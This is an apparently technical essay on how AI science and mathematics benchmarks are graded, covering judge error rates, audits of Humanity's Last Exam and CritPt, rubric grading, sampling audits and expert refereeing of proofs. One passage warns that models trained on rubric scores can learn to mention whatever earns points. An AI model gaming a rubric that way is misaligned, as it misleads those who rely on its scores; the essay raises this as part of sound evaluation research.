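Suppose a 2 kg weight and a 1 kg weight hang from opposite ends of a string over a pulley. If the string and the pulley have no mass and there is no friction, the weights accelerate at a third of *g*, the acceleration of free fall. Lean could check every step of the derivation from Newton's laws. But if the pulley is a solid disc with a mass of 2 kg, the falling weight also has to spin the disc, and the acceleration is a quarter of *g*. The first derivation is still correct, but only for a pulley with no mass.

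A scientific answer usually claims both that a result follows from a scientific model (a simplified mathematical description of a system) and that the model fits the real system well enough. An exact checker can certify the first claim, but supporting the second requires observations of the real system.

### The strongest check for each kind of answer

| Kind of answer | Strongest practical check | What it leaves open |
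|---|---|---|
| Formula in physics | Symbolic equality with a reference, plus units and limiting cases | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Numerical result | Independently written code, convergence, a justified tolerance | Whether the code solves the right equations |
| Computed design | Simulation | Effects that the simulator omits |
| Empirical claim | Measurement and independent replication | Errors that the experiments share |

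#### Formulas

Let *m*₁ be the heavier mass, *m*₂ the lighter one, *T* the tension in the string and *a* the downward acceleration of the heavier weight. With a massless pulley, Newton's second law gives one equation for each weight:

$$m_1g-T=m_1a,\qquad T-m_2g=m_2a.$$

Adding them removes *T* and leaves

$$a=\frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,g.$$

Now suppose a response forgets that the force has to move both weights, and divides by *m*₁ alone:

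$$a=\frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1}\,g.$$

A dimensional check compares only units, so this answer passes, because a ratio of masses has no units. The answer also passes two limiting cases, giving zero when the weights are equal and free fall when *m*₂ is zero. It fails the third case, in which *m*₁ shrinks to zero. The other weight should then fall freely and *a* should be −*g*, but the formula grows without limit.

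Checking limiting cases can show that a formula is wrong but can't certify that it is right. If we square both masses wherever they appear in the correct formula, the new formula still has the right units and gives the right value in all three limiting cases. But for weights of 2 kg and 1 kg, it gives 3*g*/5 instead of *g*/3.

Language models overlook such limits too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics tests. One question about electrons on a lattice allowed the case where they can't hop between sites. The system can't superconduct in that case, but in all four attempts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the claim that it does.

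To accept a formula, a grader has to compare it with a reference, so it again has to recognize when two different expressions are equivalent. PHYBench, one of the six tests, scores an answer by how much its expression differs from the stored one. It gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the stored answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

#### Numbers

Many scientific problems have no closed formula, so a program solves the equations in small steps. Each time the step size is halved, the result should change by less. If it doesn't, the steps are too coarse or the program has a bug. Comparing the result with that of a second, independently written program can expose coding mistakes. But a simulation of the two weights that leaves out the pulley's mass still converges to the wrong motion, and so does a second program written from the same description. Even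 these checks are often unavailable, and *BenchEvolver* had to use a weaker one for its scientific programming tasks.

The grader also needs a tolerance. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts a number as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. If our pulley had a mass of 0.25 kg, a response that ignored that mass would be off by about 4% and would pass. The right tolerance depends on what the problem is meant to test, so physicists set the tolerances for the test in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025).

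#### Designs

A design for a bridge, an antenna or a molecule resembles a witness, with a simulator in place of the checking program. Unlike the checking program, a simulator can run exactly as written and still incorrectly predict how the design would behave in the real world.

A mild-steel rod 1 m long and 1 cm thick can carry about 20,000 newtons in compression before the steel gives way. But if its ends can pivot, the rod bows sideways and collapses under about 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a heavy adult. A simulator that compares stress with strength but ignores buckling would accept nearly twenty times the load that makes the rod collapse. A model searching for the lightest frame would be rewarded for choosing thin rods that would buckle.

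#### Findings

An experiment that tests a hypothesis works like a checker with a true and a false acceptance rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed effects are real, and that experiments detect 80% of the real effects and report 5% of the others by chance. Testing all 1,000 then yields 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so only 64% of the positive results are correct. If another laboratory repeats those 125 experiments with the same error rates, about 64 true findings and two false ones replicate, and 97% of the replicated findings are correct.

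That improvement requires the errors in the two experiments to be independent. If both laboratories use the same contaminated chemical or miscalibrated instrument, replication adds as little as asking a judge to check again for a flaw it always misses.

### VerifyBench: grading scientific answers with small judges

Scientific answers are hard to compare even when the reference answer is right, because the same thing can have several names. "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same substance, and an organism may have both a Latin and an everyday name. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges handle such answers. They collected 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses and academic competitions, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them. Two people labelled whether each response matched the reference,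 and a third reviewed their labels. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

The judges were small open models, some trained for grading and some general-purpose. Li and colleagues report each judge's overall accuracy and true acceptance rate, but not its false acceptance rate, which can be reconstructed from the published percentages. Those percentages fit a test with about 1,000 responses each in mathematics, chemistry and physics but only about 250 in biology, although the stated design has about 1,000 there too. The table compares a specialised judge with one of the best general ones when both read the full response.

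| Field | Right answers rejected, specialised (xVerify-8B) | Right answers rejected, general (Qwen3-14B) | Wrong answers accepted, specialised (reconstructed) | Wrong answers accepted, general (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44% | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Chemistry | 4% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Biology | 9% | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| Physics | 7% | 1% | 8% | 14% |

In every field, the general judge accepted more wrong answers than the specialised judge. The specialised judge rejected few right answers in chemistry, but nearly half of them in mathematics. The false acceptance rates in biology may be high because the answers are in words, and a wrong term can look close enough to the right one. The biology and physics figures are rough because each is based on fewer than 140 wrong answers.

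As with proofs, these error rates matter most on a hard test, where right answers are rare. If a solver got 10% of biology questions right and the general judge graded its answers, only about three in ten of the answers the judge accepted would be correct.

Li and colleagues suggest using a general judge as a first filter and a specialised one second. This should reduce false acceptances, but in mathematics the second judge would still reject many correct answers. The responses in their study came from a single solver, and larger judges would probably do better. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) offers a complementary test of 2,500 items across five fields, including correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms.

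### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

VerifyBench takes its reference answers as given. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions in over a hundred subjects, shows how hard it is to establish such answers. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised the project and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes and could generally submit a question only if leading models failed it. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

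These contributors had much the same incentive as the setter in self-play. Review was the safeguard, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind each answer.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, used people and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

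The organisers estimated lower rates. They had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, fixed the kinds of fault this revealed, and repeated the process with a new sample. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole set, and at about 18% in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted every question that at least one expert disputed.

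Part of the dispute is about when an objection counts as an error. The organisers argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decisive old paper, and that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience. Both points are reasonable, but answers that depend on unpublished experience are hard for anyone else to confirm. A question that only its author can verify may be a poor test item even if its answer is correct.

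#### The verified edition

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using experts and repeated attempts by several models. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the explanation, which isn't scored, so the 46% revised is not an error rate. On text questions where they had changed the problem or the answer, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher than before.

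A simple program could catch some of the errors. For example, one physics answer gave a negative value for an energy that has to be positive. Other errors depended on facts about the world. A medical question placed the cause of an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brain, and no calculation would have revealed that.

The fields also differed in how often experts could reach a verdict. Among questions that failed the first check, 37% of the mathematical answers were definitely wrong. In physics and engineering, the reviewers could not reach a verdict on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

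#### The physics audit

Ansari and colleagues later examined the 98 text-only physics questions in HLE that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed the failures to the question or its stored answer in 86 cases, to the grader in four and to the model in eight. As with FrontierMath, most of the questions that a strong model never solved were defective. There were 202 text-only physics questions in total, so at least 86 of them, or about 43%, were defective by this standard, which counts missing assumptions as well as wrong answers.

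After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. But removing 86 questions on which a model scored zero would by itself raise its score from 47% to about 82%. The higher score is therefore only as reliable as the auditors' verdicts on those questions.

### Exact answers, code and rubrics

Some recent science tests restrict their questions so that a program can grade the answers, while others allow open questions and rely on experts to write marking schemes.

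CritPt applies the first approach as fully as possible. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 research-level problems. Each answer is a number, a symbolic expression or a Python function, and a purpose-built program grades it. If a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model submits a function instead, which the grader runs on test cases. The physicists also avoided answers a model could guess, such as 0, ½ or π. The test has to leave out work that doesn't end in an answer the program can grade, so a model can interpret or plan an experiment but can't run one.

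CritPt keeps its answers private so that models cannot train on them, which also makes errors hard to find. On the official grading server, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues derived their own solutions to 56 of these and used a judge to compare answers. Without changing any problem statement, they measured 83%. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, though the model's access to tools in their run may also have helped. Outsiders can't check where the two sets of answers differ because the official solutions are private.

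An exact grader also doesn't check how a model reached its answer. Ren and colleagues looked for correct answers that came from guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of the derivation the problem called for. The share of such answers was 2% on ordinary problems, 28% on olympiad problems and 37% on HLE. In physics, two-thirds of the cases involved guessing a formula and then fitting or checking it. These figures come from a judge that agreed with experts about 75% of the time.

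Whether such an answer should count depends on the purpose of the test. One example from Ren and colleagues gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, tried the primes nearby and multiplied them, which Ren and colleagues classify as a shortcut. The multiplication proves that the answer is right, because a number has only one factorisation into primes, but the model didn't use the number theory that the problem was supposed to test.

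*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches. Its Olympiad questions have short answers, while each Research question has a ten-point rubric, which GPT-5 uses to judge answers. One item in a chemistry rubric awards a full point for explaining why the usual one-step synthesis gives little control over certain positions in a molecule, and half a point for a vaguer explanation. An answer counts as successful if it earns at least seven points. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set.

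The rubric gives credit for intermediate reasoning, which an exact grader cannot do. A response can also succeed with three points missing, possibly including those for the conclusion. Wang and colleagues expect more noise in the Research scores, so question difficulty is not the only difference between the 25% and 77% scores.

Two later tests extend the use of rubrics. *ScienceArena* (2026) uses official marking schemes from thirteen science olympiads and calibrates its judge against marks that pairs of olympiad medallists agreed on. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) asks models to reconstruct whole research projects. The physicists who contributed the projects write the rubrics, which may cover whether a model finds the key references or respects realistic experimental constraints. These rubrics cover criteria that no program could check, but each reflects one specialist's view of how the project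 should go.

### What stronger verification would need

Simulators would need a record of where they can be trusted. A builder can compare a simulator with measurements, state the range of conditions in which the two agree, and reject designs outside that range. Designs known to have failed in practice are especially good tests, since a simulator that approves them is too lenient.

Each problem would also have to list its assumptions. One CritPt problem is to find the lowest energy of a lattice of quantum spins with all the coupling strengths set to 1. It doesn't specify which of two standard spin conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four. An auditor repaired the problem by writing out the energy formula in full. Listing the assumptions also helps later readers see which real systems the answer applies to.

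For a question about the world, the best reference is an independent measurement that the solver could not have seen. If a laboratory measured the acceleration of the two weights as 2.5 ± 0.1 m/s², that would rule out a third of *g* (3.27 m/s²) and fit a quarter of *g* (2.45 m/s²). The measurement would reveal the error in the physical assumptions that Lean could not detect. But measurements cost far more than running a program, and a training run may need thousands of labels.

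#### Labels that can change

A measured reference has an error bar, and an expert's reference has some chance of being wrong. Most tests discard this information and store only the answer. Zhai and colleagues instead publish their 689 uncertain questions with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Scores can then be reported as ranges, whereas a single figure would hide how much remains unknown. If a model solves half of the other 1,811 questions, its score on the full set must lie between 36% and 64%, depending on how many of the uncertain ones it got right.

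A builder can also correct a score for human error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same correction to human graders that works for judges with known acceptance rates. In mathematics, a builder can find those rates by testing experts on formally proved results, but in an unsettled area of biology, there may be nothing to compare the experts with except other experts.

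Labels should also be open to revision. HLE's organisers plan to update a version called HLE-Rolling with corrections and new questions. Judges can help decide which answers to recheck. Scale AI reports that a single language model caught 23% of wrong answers in its expert-level data, while a debate between models caught 82%. But across its tests, debate also flagged correct answers more often, by an average of 29 percentage points. These false flags are tolerable if an expert reviews every flag, but they make debate a poor basis for deleting questions automatically.

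### When expert rubrics are enough

Much of this may be unnecessary. A developer who wants to know which of two models gives better help with research needs a fair comparison, and errors that affect both models equally won't change their order. Wang and colleagues report that the judge's marks did not differ meaningfully from human ones when both used the rubric. Scientists also rely heavily on this kind of judgement, as peer reviewers seldom repeat the experiments they assess. A test limited to certified answers would leave out most of what scientists do, including choosing a question and designing an experiment.

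This is a good case for using rubrics to compare models on work that experts already understand. But agreement between a judge and a human marker shows only that both apply the rubric the same way. Where the rubric is wrong, both will mark down a correct response. The risk grows when developers train on the scores, because a model can learn to mention whatever earns points. If someone intends to build a design or treat patients based on an answer, a high rubric score can justify an experiment but can't replace it.

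No one can write a rubric containing the answer to an open problem. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of a kind that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures. The agents did not fully solve any of them and made much less progress than such agents had made in mathematics, possibly because an agent working on a conjecture can test each attempt with Lean or a witness checker, while physics rarely has a comparable test.

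## Choosing checks and auditing what they miss

The best check for a problem depends mainly on the form of its answer. A builder can therefore sort problems into the six kinds in the table, give each the strongest check the budget allows, and measure how often that check fails on the hardest problems. The builder can then make the problems harder as long as the error rate stays within the tolerance, which shrinks as valid unsolved problems become rarer.

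| Kind of answer | Strongest affordable check | Cost | What it guarantees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number or formula | A program compares it with the reference, and a judge reviews the rejections | Seconds of computing | The response equals the reference | The reference is wrong, or the program rejects an equivalent form |
| Witness | A program written for that problem | Expert hours to write and test the program, then almost nothing | The object has the required properties | The program is too lenient |
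| Formal statement | Lean's kernel, run through Comparator | Up to hundreds of dollars per attempt, plus expert time to read the statement | The proof establishes the formal statement | The statement differs from the intended problem |
| Written proof | Two or three expert referees, with a judge as a filter | One or two expert-days per proof | Nothing certain, only that specialists found no fatal gap | A fluent argument skips the hardest step |
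| Estimate | A program applies a published scoring rule | Almost nothing once the true value is known | The distance from the true value | The tolerance lets a wrong method pass |
| Empirical claim | A new measurement, independently replicated | Days to years of laboratory work | Agreement within the error bars, under the conditions tested | Both experiments share a fault |

Changing the question can move a problem to a row with an easier check. For example, a problem about every *n* can be changed to ask only for the value at *n* = 100. Other problems, such as the olympiad tiling problem, need both a witness and a proof.

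For the third row, an expert still has to compare the formal statement with the intended problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed this out about ten results that OpenAI had announced with Lean certificates. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet made this comparison for the certificates among the hundreds of preprints OpenAI had released four days earlier.

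The table covers grading. A stored answer also needs a validity check, and the best practical one is often a second solution by someone who has not seen the first.

### How many accepted items to audit

Some invalid items will pass any check, and experts can estimate how many by examining a random sample of the accepted items. If 1% of the accepted items are invalid, the chance that 300 randomly chosen ones are all valid is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if experts find no invalid items in a random sample of 300, the builder can be 95% confident that the invalid share is below 1%.

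If a random sample of *n* items contains no invalid ones, the invalid share of the whole set is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ruling out an invalid share of 10% takes 29 clean checks, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Small sets need somewhat fewer. In a finished set of 500 problems, 225 clean checks rule out five or more invalid ones at the same confidence.

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. Deleting the faulty item doesn't bring the limit back down, because the error is evidence that such items get through. A builder who wants to allow for one error should plan on 473 checks from the start.

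The calculation assumes that experts catch every error in the problems they check. On FrontierMath, second reviewers found errors in 5% of problems, and a later review changed 42%. If missed errors explain the whole gap, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. At that rate, reviewers could find no errors in a sample of 300 problems when up to about 8% of the full set was invalid. Auditors should therefore solve each problem again, with help from models, before they read the stored solution.

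#### Sampling the hard items

The sample has to come from the items that the builder will actually use. Suppose a judge accepts 10,000 pairs. Models solve 9,800 of them, all valid, and fail on the other 200, of which 60 are invalid. Since 0.6% of the accepted pairs are invalid, a sample of 300 from the whole pool has a 16% chance of containing no invalid pairs, and the builder would be right to conclude that fewer than 1% of the pool is invalid. But if the builder publishes only the 200 unsolved problems, 30% of the published set is invalid, and a sample of 30 from it would contain about nine invalid pairs. Each time the builder raises the difficulty, a new audit is needed because the old one covers an easier set.

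Auditing the accepted items also takes fewer checks than proving that the judge is good enough. In the earlier example, 30% of generated pairs were invalid and 1% of valid ones went unsolved. To keep invalid problems to at most one in ten of those published, the judge could accept at most 0.23% of invalid pairs. To establish a rate that low, the judge would have to reject about 1,300 invalid pairs without accepting any. Checking 29 published problems and finding them all valid would establish the one-in-ten limit directly.

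#### Errors that two judges share

Experts' time is scarce, so builders often ask them to settle only the cases where two judges disagree. This finds many errors but can't show how many remain.

Suppose two judges grade 1,000 wrong proofs and each accepts 100. If their mistakes are independent, they both accept about 10 of the same proofs and disagree on about 180. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they might both accept 80 and disagree on only 40. If experts then settle every disagreement, about 10 wrong proofs will still be marked correct in the first case and 80 in the second. Judges who rarely disagree can therefore leave more errors than judges who disagree often.

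Voting by a single model has the same weakness. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, samples three verdicts from GPT-5.5 and accepts a proof if at least two are favourable. The protocol also provides for targeted expert audits, but these must include unanimously accepted proofs to catch flaws that GPT-5.5 always misses.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

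A builder who knows a judge's true acceptance rate *t* and false acceptance rate *f* can correct a model's score without rechecking every response. If the judge passes a share *q* of the responses, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat a=\frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

With *q* = 30%, *t* = 90% and *f* = 10%, the corrected score is 25%. But suppose *f* was estimated from only 50 wrong responses, of which the judge accepted five. A 95% confidence interval for *f* then runs from about 3% to 22%, and the corrected score could be anywhere from 12% to 31%. Collecting more verdicts from the judge would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels.

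*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this uncertainty by bounding the judge's two error rates. The method combines a small set with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with only judge labels. It then estimates the accuracy and error rates that make all these labels most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds. In the paper's experiments, the bounds come from the human-labelled set.

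On data about toxic comments and unsafe responses, this lowered the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates separately for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. If the error is mostly random variation, these reductions match the effect of adding roughly 10% and 40% more human labels. The gains are useful, but the method still needs human labels, and Shen and colleagues did not test it on mathematics.

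Wrong limits can bias the corrected score however much data the builder collects. Shen and colleagues found this lasting bias in the simpler case where the builder assumes a fixed value for each rate and those values are wrong. On a hard test, the assumed false acceptance rate matters more. If a model gets 95% of its responses wrong, a small mistake in *f* shifts the corrected score 19 times as much as an equal mistake in *t*.

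#### When the error rates vary

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates on the items being scored differ from those on the sample used to measure them. Suppose *t* is 90% and *f* is 10% on that sample, but 70% and 20% on the hard problems. A model that gets 10% of the hard problems right will have 25% of its responses accepted, and the formula will give a corrected estimate of 19%.

The formula also does not correct a comparison between models when the rates differ between them. If the judge accepts 20% of one model's wrong responses instead of the assumed 10%, the formula gives an estimate of 21% for a true accuracy of 10%.

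Measuring the rates separately for each group solves this only if the groups separate the cases where the judge behaves differently. Grouping by the judge's confidence won't isolate flaws that it confidently overlooks. For a hard mathematics test, grouping by solver pass rate and model is probably better, although it takes many labels. Checking 50 wrong responses from each of five models at each of four difficulty tiers would take 1,000 expert checks.

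Even a perfect correction applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which accepted responses are wrong, so it can't remove the errors from a problem set or from the rewards in a training run.

### Filtering proofs before experts read them

Some projects need to find a few correct proofs among many wrong ones. Experts read whatever the judge accepts, so a false acceptance wastes their time, but a false rejection may lose a discovery. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of valid solutions that the judge may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

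If a share *p* of the candidates is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they find is

$$1+\frac{(1-p)f}{p\,t}.$$

When 2% of candidates are valid, experts who read every candidate read 50 for each valid one. If they read only the candidates passed by a judge that accepts 95% of valid ones and 64% of invalid ones, they read 34 for each valid one.

Nie and colleagues improve on this by separating the search for errors from the decision about them, reasoning that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. One model examines the whole solution, then its halves and quarters, and lists anything that might be wrong. A validator then classifies each possible error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if the validator classifies any one error as serious in enough of those 16 verdicts.

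The table compares this method with 16 ordinary verdicts on the whole proof, allowing at most 5% of valid solutions to be rejected. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge throughout.

| Test set | Invalid proofs rejected by voting | By proposing and validating errors | With a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (student contest) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiads) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
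| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

At the research-level rates, experts would read about 34 candidates for each valid one with voting, 23 with the new method, and 20 with the trained validator.

These results are probably optimistic. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used to report results, so the 5% cap may not hold on new ones. Confirming the cap with 95% confidence would take 59 valid solutions with none rejected, and the builder lacks valid solutions to hard problems. In Putnam100, the valid examples are official solutions and the invalid ones come from models, so a validator could do well partly by recognising whether a model wrote the proof. Some of the training data came from the same collection, and the gain from training was much smaller on the research problems.

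The method has nevertheless found mistakes, confirmed by experts, in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues checked with it, although the main conclusions still held after revision. The method also found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a long-standing problem in number theory.

This approach suits a search for rare correct proofs. A builder filtering machine-written problems should instead cap the false acceptance rate and accept more false rejections, because the generator can easily replace a valid problem that the judge discards, while an invalid one that passes may stay in the test for years.

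### Asking people to rule on objections

Experts can also save time by judging a single disputed step instead of a whole proof. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build a benchmark without trusted reference answers.

One model writes a question and answers it. The other models look for faults in both, and the system drops the question if any fault is upheld. The other models then answer the surviving questions. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or objects to it, pointing to something specific such as a counterexample or a missing justification. After a short debate, models not involved in the dispute vote on the objection. A unanimous vote is final. If the vote is split, a person decides whether the objection is right.

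Eight models wrote 352 questions across 44 fields of mathematics, giving 2,464 pairs of a question and an answering model. The process needed little human judgement. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 answers outright, and only 44 of the roughly 600 objections to answers went to a person. Including disputes over the questions and their authors' own answers, people ruled on 61 claims in the main experiment and 125 in preliminary runs. All the labelling took about 90 person-hours, or about half an hour per claim if that total includes the preliminary runs.

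The resulting ranking of the eight models agreed well with their results in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. It also changed little when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and many flawed tests would put models so different in ability in roughly the right order.

The method relies on critics finding the errors. If the author of a question makes the same mistake as the model answering it, the author accepts the answer and nobody else examines it. To look for such cases, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It found 4.2% of the pairs incompatible, meaning at least one answer in each was wrong. Among the four strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. This is reassuring about errors that differ between models, but the comparison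 can't detect a mistake that two models share, because their answers are compatible.

The experiment also didn't reach the level of difficulty that Marro and colleagues designed the method for. They want to compare models on questions too hard for people to check, but GPT-5.4 judged 97% to 99% of the four strongest models' answers correct. Harder questions would produce more convincing false answers, and perhaps more objections that an adjudicator can't settle. A builder could test this by having experts fully check a random sample of unchallenged answers.

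### First Proof and the cost of expert referees

First Proof shows what it takes to have experts read every proof. In its first round, in February 2026, the organisers published ten research problems for anyone to try. Some of the resulting solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

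*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten mathematical problems. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help, and they produced 39 submissions. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised proofs, with two or three reading each one.

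A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers asked referees to count an error as minor if a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six problems and missed a seventh because of a technical failure, which may be why Howlett gives its score as "six or seven".

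The referees caught errors that a judge without specialist knowledge could easily miss. On one problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem it cited from an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. On another, it used a result that holds *almost* everywhere as though it held everywhere. Referees often found routine steps worked out in detail and the hardest step left to "standard arguments". Their verdicts were still judgements, and they debated whether to reject one submission or ask for major revisions.

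Running the four systems cost about $9,100 in total, from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for a system from the University of California, Los Angeles. The referees' time was probably the larger expense. Thirty people met for two days, which is 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half per submission. Even at an assumed $500 a day, that would come to $30,000, not counting travel or the work of writing and checking the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues say only that the funding they gave referees was modest.

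Repeating the test on new models takes ten new unpublished results, because the organisers publish the solutions each time. According to First Proof (2026), the third round, in October 2026, again brought thirty reviewers together for two days. Computing, by contrast, became much cheaper between the rounds. ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888, down from about $3,200 in the second round, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36.

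The third round also gave negative marks for wrong proofs, so that a system would score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the problems and solved three. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so poor citation no longer affected the mark for a correct argument.

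Expert refereeing gives the most trustworthy labels available for written proofs, but only a few of them. With ten problems, a gap of nine to seven is too small to show reliably which system is better. At 39 submissions a round, checking 300 proofs would take eight rounds.

Running a new system on the published problems and having a model grade the results takes far fewer resources. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a second language model to compare its system's results on the third round with the published answers. These grades cover only the system's conclusions, so a correct conclusion with a broken proof could still count as a success.
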